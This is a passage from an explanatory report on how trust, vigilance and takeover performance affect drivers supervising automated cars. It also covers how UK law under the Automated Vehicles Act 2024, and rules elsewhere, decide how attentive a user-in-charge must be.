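Their main measure of behaviour is also hard to interpret. It counts how often a student's choice matched what the car went on to do, so letting the car continue counts as a match only if the car copes. A student who never took over would score 95% with the most accurate car and 70% with the least accurate, although she relied on the car completely in both cases. A student who became warier as the failures mounted could keep her score up by guessing which hazards the car would fail to handle, helped by the fact that all the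 failures happened in bad weather. Similar scores at all three levels of accuracy might therefore hide a change in how much students relied on the car.

Questionnaires did no better at predicting behaviour in Tang, Lu and You's *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (2026). Thirty young men with no experience of driver assistance rated their trust in automation and then used a desktop simulator in manual, semi-automated and fully automated modes. A man's trust score was not reliably related to the difference between the two automated modes in his reaction time, in how well he told real hazards from false alarms, or in how long he looked at the instruments. The three measures were also almost unrelated to each other.

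With 30 people, a correlation had to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, and the largest that Tang and colleagues found was 0.34, so a moderate link could still exist. They also measured trust before the men had used the system, whereas the prediction is about trust that grows with use. Men who scored higher on a separate questionnaire about trust in other people tended to trust automation less but were slower to brake in the semi-automated mode, a pattern the researchers called "wary but complacent".

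### Weeks of use on ordinary roads

The simulator studies all tested beginners, which is an important limitation because the prediction concerns people who have had time to get used to a system. Zhang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues recruited people who had never used an automated vehicle, Ebinger and colleagues chose people with little or no experience, and 87% of the drivers in Petersen and colleagues' simulator had never used lane-keeping assistance.

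Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 drivers and filmed them for a month (Reagan et al., 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). Ten had a Volvo that could both steer within its lane and control its speed, and the other ten had a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control only. By the end of the month, drivers using the Volvo's combined system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Once they were used to the system, they were about 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

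This is the most direct evidence that supervising drivers relax with use, since the same people changed over time in real traffic. It has two weaknesses as evidence about trust. Only ten people drove the Volvo, so one or two habitual phone users could shift the average considerably. Over a month of use, drivers also learn how long they can keep their hands off the wheel before the car warns them, so they may look away more because they understand the warnings rather than because they trust the steering more.

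Surveys reach far more people, but their results depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of the IIHS (2022) surveyed about 600 American owners of cars with driver assistance. Although all the systems required supervision, 53% of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as did 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

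*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) reports more reassuring results from an online survey with 1,137 usable responses. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 89% agreed that they trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, and 88% agreed that they monitored its performance most of the time. Only 1% said they rarely watched the road, and another 1% said they slept. Judging by these answers, high trust and close monitoring go together.

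Two things make the monitoring figure less reliable. The questionnaire's introduction told respondents that a driver's "eyes remain on the road", so they knew the correct answer before they gave theirs. They also reported texting, making calls and eating more often with the automation on than in manual driving. "Most of the time" is loose enough that a driver could sincerely believe she monitors the car that much and still read messages at 70 miles an hour.

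The differences between brands in the IIHS survey are also easy to misread. Super Cruise may inspire too much confidence, or its owners may have meant something different when they called it self-driving, because it allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. They had also chosen to buy the system, which may explain some of the difference.

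### What else could make drivers look away

This kind of self-selection affects most of the evidence from real owners. Someone who distrusts lane centring will probably leave it off, so a study of drivers who have it on leaves out many of the low-trust drivers needed for an informative comparison. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited respondents partly through Tesla charging stations and owners' clubs, and also sent the survey to Toyota's European staff. Four-fifths of the respondents were men. Enthusiasts may trust their cars more than other owners do and also monitor them more closely, out of interest in how they work. That could make trust look harmless in a survey even if it leads ordinary owners to look away from the road.

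Data from real roads can mislead in the opposite direction, by making trust seem to reduce watching more than it does. Drivers tend to switch assistance on when driving is easy, such as on a dry, half-empty motorway, where they would probably glance at their phones more even if they were steering themselves. With experience, they may also learn to save the system for such stretches. A camera would then record less watching with every month of use, even though drivers had only become better at choosing when to use the system.

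Novelty complicates any comparison between the first week and the fourth. New owners watch the car closely, partly because they are nervous and partly because a steering wheel that turns by itself is interesting. That interest would fade even if their trust in the system never changed. Some of the increase that Reagan and colleagues recorded could therefore be drivers returning to their ordinary habits, which for many include using a phone.

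A better study would compare the same drivers on the same roads with the system on and off, over several months, and measure their trust often enough to show whether it changed before their gaze did. It would also need current cars. The Volvo in the IIHS trial required hands on the wheel, and its results may not carry over to hands-free systems that warn drivers who look away. City streets also differ from motorways, because crossings and cyclists give drivers more reasons to look up.

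### How large is the effect?

Drivers seem to look away from the road more when the car is driving, even before they have had time to learn to trust it. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which people looked at the road 75% of the time when driving manually and 41% when the car drove itself. Cai and colleagues also tested 34 people in a simulator with a Level 3 system and no films or games. In manual mode the drivers consistently watched the road, but in automated mode they looked for long periods at the car's built-in display.

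The differences associated with trust are smaller than the 34-point difference between manual and automated driving. In Petersen and colleagues' study, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell by six percentage points when the car began to give messages. In the study by Ebinger and colleagues, the share of time spent watching the video differed by 15 points between sun and rain, but trust was only one of several possible causes. The gap between trusting and wary drivers in Dalian was about 16 points in the first ten minutes and then shrank. These studies differ too much in their tasks and measures for an exact comparison.

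Drivers therefore probably do watch the road less as they come to trust the system, at least when they have something else to look at. Trust is one of several influences, and its effect can disappear within minutes if the car swerves or it starts to rain. The studies also mix Level 3 users, who are allowed to watch a video, with supervising drivers, who are not. Reagan and colleagues filmed supervising drivers, which makes the change they recorded over a month more troubling, although the finding is based on ten drivers and the change might have causes other than trust.

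A supervising driver's stated trust in the system is a poor guide to whether she is watching the road. A driver who rates her trust at six out of seven might be watching the traffic closely or answering her messages, and an eye-tracking camera would distinguish the two better than another questionnaire.

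## How well can people monitor a system that rarely fails, or take over when it asks?

In practice, a driver who wants to give the road a third of her attention does so by glancing up at intervals, and whether she sees a hazard in time depends on how much warning it gives. Suppose she has to notice an obstacle within three seconds of its coming into view. If she glances up every three seconds, she will always see it in time. If she glances up every ten seconds, she will see it in time in about 30% of cases. On a straight, empty road where she has 12 seconds to notice an obstacle, glancing up every ten seconds would be enough to catch every one.

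People can therefore watch a motorway with only part of their attention, as they do in simulators when they divide their time between a video and the road. It is less clear whether anyone can hold their attention at a chosen level for an hour. Research on watching for rare events suggests that people struggle to sustain even full attention.

### What happens after half an hour

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key when it did. In his 1948 results, volunteers who watched for two hours missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*.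 The difficulty was in waiting for the jumps, since anyone told when to look could have seen them easily.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same effect in a simulated automated car. For 40 minutes, participants only had to watch the road for hazards the automation might miss. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they detected. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

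In a follow-up study reported in Auto Dealer Today's *Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019), drivers' ability to react to hazards that the car could not detect fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes. A drop of that size can multiply the failures a driver misses, which are the ones that harm other road users. In the worked illustration of attention and failure rates, a fully attentive driver misses fewer than 1% of failures. If she caught 21% fewer, she would miss more than a fifth of them. With one failure in a million miles, the expected harm would rise from about $7 to about $215 per 1,000 miles, though she would be working as hard as before.

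The size of the effect on real roads is uncertain. A motorway is more varied than a clock face, drivers can take breaks, and someone steering by hand may also tire after 40 minutes. But an experiment has to include enough hazards to measure performance, while a supervising driver might wait years for a failure that requires her to intervene. People generally do worse in laboratory vigilance tasks when signals are rarer.

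### The better the machine, the harder the job

Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew largely on industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge doubted that even a well-motivated person could keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour.

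Taking over is also difficult because manual skill fades without use, and because someone who steps in during an emergency has to work out under pressure what the process is doing and what it will probably do next. An operator who had been running it by hand would already know. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

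Drivers may have less time to respond than her operators, sometimes only seconds, and they usually get no training. Their advantage is that most of them still drive by hand on local trips, and braking for an obstacle is a familiar action. Still, a driver whose car handles everything except the strangest situations will meet those situations with little recent practice on motorways, so the system's better record overstates how much safer the driver and system are together.

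In the early 2010s, Google's self-driving car project let employees use cars that drove themselves on motorways, told them to keep watching the road, and filmed them. John Krafcik, who later ran the project under its new name, Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the footage showed people putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, napping. Google gave up on the supervised product and concentrated on cars that would need no human driver. This is the company's own account, given without figures years later, when it had driverless cars to promote. It is still informative, because some employees stopped paying attention even though they knew that the car was experimental and that their employer was watching.

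### Looking without being ready

Cameras and reminders might be enough if the problem were only where drivers look. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the reactions of the 76 drivers in two of those experiments.

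These 76 people sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 kilometres an hour, while a safety driver in the back seat acted as the automation. The experimenters had told them to supervise the car and that it might not handle some things, such as objects in the lane. They received a reminder if they looked away too long or too often. Then the car in front pulled out of the lane, revealing either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

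The reminders had kept people's eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking straight at it. Pipkorn and colleagues found that the drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking. Some never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how soon people responded. Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

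A driver steering by hand who sees a stationary car knows she has to avoid it herself, but a supervising driver also has to judge whether her car has detected it. After half an hour in which the car has dealt with everything, it is reasonable to give it another second, but if she has only three seconds in total, waiting may leave her too little time to act. She needs an accurate idea of what the system will do next as well as a clear view of the road.

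Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle crashed. But they gave that rating afterwards, and a driver who has just hit a rubbish bag has a reason to say she was relying on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite another analysis, in which 70% of those who crashed had paid relatively little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. A driver may be looking at the obstacle at the critical moment and still be affected by not having watched the road earlier.

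In a 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising the automation began to brake or steer significantly later than people driving manually and came closer to a collision. The study found only one isolated difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, and describes it as a possible chance result. This fits the test-track evidence that the delay can come between seeing a hazard and acting on it.

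Drivers can also watch the road closely and still lose track of whether the automation is on, a mistake known as mode confusion. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, filmed 12 people driving a Tesla with its Autopilot assistance on public roads in Warwickshire. Four of them were mistaken at least once about whether Autopilot was on. One driver held their hands just off the wheel, ready to intervene, without noticing that a slight touch had already switched off the automatic steering, so nobody was steering even though the driver was alert and watching the road. The sample is small and the software is now old, but the study shows that attentive drivers can make this mistake.

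### From the signal to the steering wheel

A user-in-charge instead has to take over when the car prompts them. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a take-over into perception, cognition, decision-making and response.

For the woman watching a film on the wet motorway, taking over begins when she notices the chime and looks up. She then has to work out that the cones ahead close her lane and that a van is beside her. She must choose between braking and moving over, put down whatever she is holding, find the wheel and pedals, and act. Some of these steps overlap, since she can reach for the wheel while working out what is happening on the road.

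Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. They defined take-over time as the time from a request or a critical event on the road to the driver's first intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 85 metres. But the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

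To find out what lengthens the time, the meta-analysis compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on take-over time | Studies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the system's limit | 1.35 seconds longer | More than five |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer | More than five |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds longer | Five or fewer |
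| Other traffic present | 0.49 seconds longer | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | 0.29 seconds longer | More than five |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | 0.54 seconds shorter | Five or fewer |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter | More than five |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds shorter | Five or fewer |

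People do not always respond as fast as they can, which explains the odd-looking result in the first row. A driver with plenty of time may check her mirrors and adjust her seat before she takes the wheel. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Drivers may therefore take over slowly because they are being careful, or quickly because they are in trouble.

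Practice makes the laboratory averages look rather too good. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car handles nearly everything will seldom face an urgent request, so she will be more like a participant on her first attempt. She might get plenty of practice with routine requests, such as at her usual exit each evening, but those are less demanding than steering around a closed lane.

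An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Suppose drivers take three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and their times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 2% would still not have touched the controls after seven seconds, and about 0.3% after ten. Real results could be worse, because the published averages leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time limit. According to one earlier review they describe, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds is adequate.

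### Touching the controls is only the start

Most take-over times are measured only until the driver first touches the brake or moves the wheel, so they don't show whether she has the car under control. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Designing only for short take-over times could encourage such reactions.

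When a driver first touches the controls, she may still be busy with another activity. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) found that people who were asked to take over while texting often switched between the message and the road before they fully resumed driving. How they switched depended on the time available, which task they considered more important, and how far they had got with the message. Drivers may use extra time to keep texting as well as to study the road.

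Take-overs on real roads can look much faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites an analysis of 1,143 take-overs, reported by four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds overall. Such figures normally come from trials with trained test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, so they are little evidence of how quickly a commuter absorbed in a film would take over.

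Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 short recordings of 364 ordinary drivers taking over from Level 2 assistance. These drivers were supervising the system, and in most of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they started to intervene before it switched off. Wang and Zhou looked closely at 2,031 cases in which the car was catching up with a vehicle ahead as the assistance disengaged. They measured *time to collision*, which is how long it would take the two vehicles to meet if neither changed speed. A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at five metres a second has a time to collision of four seconds.

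In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch to manual control than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the assistance went off. These figures don't prove that the drivers responded badly, because a car closing on another will usually keep closing until the brakes have had time to work. The comparison also doesn't show how the same drivers would have fared without assistance, and many of the recordings came from enthusiasts who had fitted their cars with open-source driving software. But even a driver who is already watching needs a safety margin longer than the time it takes to reach the pedal.

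### Cars that let drivers look away

Level 3 cars have been on sale for several years, but there is very little public evidence about how their owners respond to requests to take over. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues took 30 people who had never driven such a car onto a German motorway in a Mercedes with Drive Pilot. The system could then drive itself in dense traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 out of 7 after one drive. Nine people still felt they had to keep monitoring the car, but they expected to relax with experience. Participants found the automated drive as demanding as driving manually.

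The study used questionnaires and interviews and was not designed to time take-overs. Drive Pilot also stayed on for only 3.2 minutes at a time on average. Drivers could form an opinion of the car in that time, but the study provides little evidence of how they would respond to a take-over request after an hour of films. The nine anxious participants got hardly any relief from vigilance, which shows that being allowed to look away does not immediately make people feel able to do it.

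Further evidence may be slow to arrive, because manufacturers have been withdrawing these systems. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW left its version out of the revised 7 Series because of weak demand. Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from its updated S-Class, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. A trade article, FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy*, adds the difficulty of guaranteeing a safe handover, but neither company's stated reasons are evidence that owners were failing to take over.

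Mercedes is promoting Level 2 assistance that works in cities as well as on motorways in place of Drive Pilot. According to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, the company considers this more useful in everyday driving. It may well be, but customers also have to supervise the system for more miles, and people find supervision hard to sustain.

### Is it easier to answer than to watch?

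A defender of self-driving features can reply that the woman with her film does not have to wait for a faint signal that she would miss if her mind wandered, which is what Mackworth's volunteers found so difficult. A transition demand can be loud, shake the seat and repeat until she responds. Designers can also mount the screen on the dashboard to free her hands. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement and would ban handheld devices if take-overs could be urgent.

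Reliability may even help drivers respond to take-over requests. In a 2024 editorial, Walker and colleagues summarise an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which drivers complied with these requests and responded faster when the car behaved very reliably than when it did not. A supervising driver may watch a reliable car less, but a user-in-charge could take its requests more seriously because they are seldom unnecessary. One experiment cannot show whether this effect lasts over years of ownership.

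The strongest support for the reply is that the car need not depend on the driver responding. Good Morning America reports that drivers had ten seconds to respond to a takeover request from Drive Pilot. Mercedes-Benz says that if nobody took over despite increasingly urgent prompts, the car would brake to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on. A person who has fainted can still get through a motorway journey safely in such a car, which nobody could expect from a system that needs supervision.

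A user who is receptive to takeover requests can help only if the car detects that it needs to make one. Georges Massing of Mercedes, in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, accepted that people who are allowed to disengage from driving cannot be expected to detect urgent hazards and take over at once. The car's sensors and software have to do that monitoring instead, and the demands on them grow with speed. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 kilometres an hour but about 360 metres at 130, the speed that Auto.cz reports as the target for a future version of Drive Pilot.

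The interface that asks the driver to take over can also fail. TU Dresden (2022) and the vehicle inspection company DEKRA studied malfunctions in this interface and found that people were only partly able to take over quickly and safely when these occurred. Walker and colleagues also describe a study in which a cyberattack caused the car's screen to fail. Drivers took control, but their manual driving suffered afterwards.

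A safe stop protects people when a driver does not respond, but it helps less when the driver responds badly. If the woman looks up from her film, sees the cones and wrenches the wheel towards the van, she has responded to the transition demand well within ten seconds. It would have been safer for the car to keep control until she had looked around. Stopping also has risks, since a stationary car in a live motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it.

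It is still more realistic to ask people to respond to a takeover request than to monitor the road, provided that the car can detect its limits early and stay safe if they respond late. Both conditions are hard to engineer, and asking the user to half-watch the road won't compensate for a car that meets only one. A user might manage this for ten minutes, but after an hour of uneventful motorway driving, nobody could count on them to be looking up when the lorry ahead changed lanes.

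## How does the law decide how attentive the person must be?

How closely a driver must watch the road depends on which kind of feature is running, not on how experienced or confident she is. Someone who has relied on her car's lane-keeping for five years has to watch just as closely as someone who collected the same model this morning. In Britain, a minister has to decide which kind a feature is before anyone can use a car as self-driving.

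### From an approved feature to a personal duty

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the *self-driving test* if one of its features is designed to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in at once. "Safely" means to an acceptable standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. Ministers apply the test to particular places and conditions, so the same car could pass for a dry motorway and fail for a country lane in snow.

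A car that passes can be authorised, and the authorisation takes effect when ministers enter it in a public register. Under section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is then the user-in-charge whenever an authorised user-in-charge feature is driving. This status doesn't depend on whether the person trusts the car or watches the road, so a nervous user who watches constantly has the same status as one absorbed in a film.

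Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. For other purposes she counts as the driver, so she must not be drunk or disqualified. If she climbs into the back, she still counts as the driver under section 49 until someone else takes her place or the feature switches off.

The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking once she has chosen to leave the car. She also loses it if she deliberately tampers with the car so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions, even if she is confident that it can cope there.

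For the reverse case, suppose ministers withdraw the authorisation overnight because of a faulty software update, and she could not reasonably be expected to know. Section 51 lets her keep her immunity as if the car were still authorised. The Act protects her because she relied on an official decision about the car, and her own good opinion of it would not have been enough.

### A demand answered and a demand missed

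The woman on the wet motorway is watching a film when her car detects the roadworks and issues a transition demand. The Act sets no length for the transition period, so suppose it is ten seconds.

The screen goes dark and her seat vibrates. The car must keep driving itself safely and legally for the next ten seconds. If it passes a temporary 50 sign at 60 miles an hour in the fourth second, she commits no speeding offence, because she is still the user-in-charge. In the seventh second she takes the wheel and becomes the driver.

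Suppose the car had drifted so close to the cones before she took over that it hits one a moment later. Section 47 still protects her if the collision results from something the car did before she took over, unless her own driving since then fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the collision. If she had room to brake but swerved into the cones, she would lose that protection. A minute later, once she has passed the roadworks, she alone is responsible for any speeding.

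If she ignores the demand, the car must alert her again when the ten seconds are up, and section 48 removes her immunity for what happens from then on, even if she has not touched the wheel. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport's call for evidence on the detailed rules, states that she is then responsible for how the vehicle drives, including the consequences of failing to take over.

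The car must still act safely if she does not respond to the demand. If it drives into the cones because it fails to do so, she regains her immunity for any offence that results. If it brakes to a controlled stop and a van runs into the back of it, her position is less clear. She has no immunity, but section 49 also provides that the car's behaviour does not count as hers when she did not in fact cause it. Her liability would presumably depend largely on the offence. The Act has no separate provision for a user who misses the demand because she has fainted, though general defences in criminal law might help her.

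She could also struggle to prove her case. Section 51 requires her to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not run out after a valid demand. A demand is valid only if the car issued it in line with its authorisation requirements, so a failed vibration motor could matter a great deal to a deaf user. The burden is lighter if she argues that the car failed to deal safely with her failure to respond. She then has to produce only enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

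Most of that evidence would be in the car's records. In 2022, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission warned that the crash recorders the European Union was about to require in new cars would not identify individual vehicles or register a collision with something as light as a pedestrian. A self-driving car would need a second system to record whether the feature was on and when it issued a demand.

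### Why the Commissions wanted a sharp line

The Commissions accepted that automation improves by degrees and that a very good assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. They still wanted the law to draw a clear line between the two, partly because research shows that people monitor machines badly. They also thought it unfair for a court to hold a person accountable for failing to notice something on the road when the law allowed her to look away from it.

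Their report states that "humans either pay attention or they do not". This is too simple as psychology, since drivers in simulators readily divide their time between a video and the road, but it works better as a point about evidence. A prosecutor can show that a woman was reading when her car hit a lorry, but it would be close to impossible to show that she gave the road a fifth of her attention when she owed it a third.

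The line also affects what manufacturers build. The Commissions feared that any list of events a user must notice would reflect the system's limits rather than what a person reading her emails can be expected to see. If a car failed to detect emergency vehicles, its manufacturer could make the user responsible for noticing them, then blame her when she didn't look up. Consultation respondents also wanted cars that need no monitoring to have a clear commercial advantage. If a car that needs some monitoring could also be sold as self-driving, its manufacturer would have less reason to fix the last few failures.

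The test therefore covers every kind of monitoring. A self-driving feature has to monitor the road, check the vehicle for faults such as a failing brake, and track how well it is driving. If it meets a flood it cannot handle, it has to detect the problem and issue a transition demand. The Commissions made an exception only for events as unlikely as a meteor strike.

The Commissions thought it fair to expect a person to respond to a transition demand because the demand itself gets their attention. It has to appeal to several senses, including touch, because about one in six people in Britain has some hearing loss. The Commissions did not set a minimum time for the person to respond because the evidence was too uncertain and the right figure might differ between roads.

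The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders tested the principle with the example of a small fire in the cabin, which might not affect the driving system at first and so might not trigger a demand. The Commissions agreed that the user should respond, but saw no conflict with their test, because dealing with a fire is not part of driving. People would also expect a bus passenger to raise the alarm, even though they don't assume she is watching the road.

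The Commissions were at first willing to call a car self-driving even if someone in a control room was monitoring it on a screen. Many respondents to the consultation found it odd that watching from an office should count differently from watching in the driving seat, and the Commissions came to agree.

### Where respondents disagreed

The Scottish Law Commission and its English and Welsh counterpart had put their proposals on monitoring and transition demands in a single consultation question. They reported that 84 people and organisations answered it, with 50 agreeing, six disagreeing and 30 choosing "other", although these published counts add up to 86. Most respondents accepted that a self-driving car should not need monitoring. They disagreed mainly about Level 3, where the system may depend on a person to take over.

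A substantial minority thought that no car should count as self-driving unless it could stop safely outside the live traffic lanes when the person missed a demand to take over. Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, wanted the person to take over only after the car had reached a safe state, and argued that relying on her any earlier created a risk of injury. The insurer AXA UK feared that classing Level 3 cars as self-driving would entrench misconceptions about what they can do. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, doubted that anybody could regain awareness of the road within ten seconds without having monitored it to some extent beforehand. It wanted cars with such a short handover to stay classed as driver assistance.

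The Commissions replied that a strict rule requiring the car to leave the traffic lanes would hold it to a higher standard than a human driver, who may have nowhere to pull over on a motorway without a hard shoulder. The rule could also delay useful technology. They preferred to weigh how often a car issues demands, how often users miss them, and what happens after a missed demand.

Made-up figures show why all of these matter. If a car issues an urgent demand every 100,000 miles and one user in 100 misses it, the car will stop in a live lane about once in 10 million miles. A second car, with demands every 1,000 miles and the same miss rate, would do so about once in 100,000 miles. A regulator might tolerate the first car but would have good reason to reject the second, even if both stopped in the same way. The Commissions' approach therefore depends on manufacturers producing honest figures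 for missed demands, and the Commissions recommended that manufacturers disclose these when they apply for authorisation.

Concerns about what counted as enough time came from 28 respondents. The vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA suggested that a car should allow the person more time after heavy rain than when it detects a pedestrian on the motorway. This would give the person least time when the situation is most dangerous, though it seems sensible given what the car can detect. If the car can detect a pedestrian only a few seconds ahead, automatic braking is likely to work better than relying on someone who has been watching a film.

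Respondents also disagreed about what she may do during the journey. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted the transition period to reflect the permitted activities, such as eating, texting or watching a film. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, an insurers' research centre, wanted a public list of permitted tasks, and warned that a user who did something else might invalidate her insurance. Others objected to mobile phones because, unlike a built-in screen, a phone would not cut out when the car issued a demand. Transport for London said that drivers already use phones illegally and might be more tempted in a car that mostly drove itself.

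The Commissions recommended that the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, list acceptable and unacceptable activities. For the time being, they also wanted to make it an offence for a user-in-charge to sleep, use a handheld phone, or watch a screen that stays on during a transition demand. Ministers could lift these bans later without a new Act.

The list may not reach many people. In a 2019 poll that the Commissions cited, a third of motorists had not read the Highway Code since their driving test. The phone ban is easier to enforce at the roadside because it covers both drivers and users-in-charge. An officer who sees someone holding a phone does not have to find out which feature was on.

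### What applies in Britain now

Nobody in Britain yet meets the definition of a user-in-charge in section 46, because it requires an authorised vehicle and there are none. Ministers cannot authorise one until Parliament has approved a *statement of safety principles*, which sets out how they will judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. In October 2026, the government still had to analyse responses to its draft and Parliament had yet to vote on a final version, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, an article by the technology trade association techUK. Anyone who drives their own car in Britain must therefore watch the road, whatever its software can do.

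The Department for Transport had published that draft in June 2026. Its ten principles cover how the car drives, including anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and the standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. The draft deliberately leaves out the handover to a user-in-charge. A car could meet this standard and still be bad at getting its user's attention, so other rules will have to cover how it does that.

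Those rules are at an earlier stage. In its call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, the department asked whether there should be a minimum transition period, and whether it should vary with the situation or the person. It also asked whether all makes of car should present demands in the same way, and whether users-in-charge should have training or regular tests. techUK expected a further consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year.

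Rules for journeys in which the person on board has no duties are further along. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced that ministers had put regulations before Parliament in April to create permits for automated taxis and buses.

### How other rules draw the line

Outside Britain, the rules come from both international vehicle standards and national traffic law. UN regulations set conditions that a manufacturer must meet to have a vehicle approved in the countries that apply them. These regulations influence how much attention a system needs from the driver, but national law usually determines whether she commits an offence by looking away.

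*UN Regulation 157* covers automated lane keeping and requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a transition demand before it begins to stop by itself. The Department for Transport calls this an international benchmark in practice, but the Commissions regarded it only as a minimum for this use.

*UN Regulation 171* applies to driver assistance. The driver has to stay engaged and respond to whatever happens on the road, with or without a warning, and the car has to check that she is doing so. The driver's duties stay the same when the car's steering improves or the system is renamed, even if she trusted the car under its old name. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that Tesla has renamed Full Self-Driving as Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Germany's transport minister had called the old name "misleading", and his ministry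 argued that the system supports the driver without taking over the whole task.

A new UN regulation on automated driving systems would cover a much wider range of self-driving vehicles. In June 2026 the British government expected it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The draft sets no minimum transition period, so each manufacturer would have to justify its own in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. This allows a car with long-range sensors to give more warning than one with short-range sensors, but a driver who changes cars may have less time to respond than she is used to.

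Germany has come closest to a duty between watching the road and waiting for a signal to take over. Its Road Traffic Act lets a driver turn away from the road while an approved system drives, but she must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. She has to take over when the car signals her to, and also when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer apply. During the parliamentary debate, members of the upper house gave important road signs and bad weather as possible examples of such circumstances. These require very different levels of attention, because a driver who is reading may well hear heavy rain on the windscreen but would have to be looking up to see a road sign.

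French law also requires the user of a partly automated car to be ready to take over immediately to obey a police officer or let an emergency vehicle through. Australia's National Transport Commission has recommended a similar duty that also covers mechanical failures, but it would require the user only to avoid "undue delay". The Commissions doubted that a person absorbed in something else could reliably meet either standard. A siren might get her attention, but an officer waving from the roadside probably would not.

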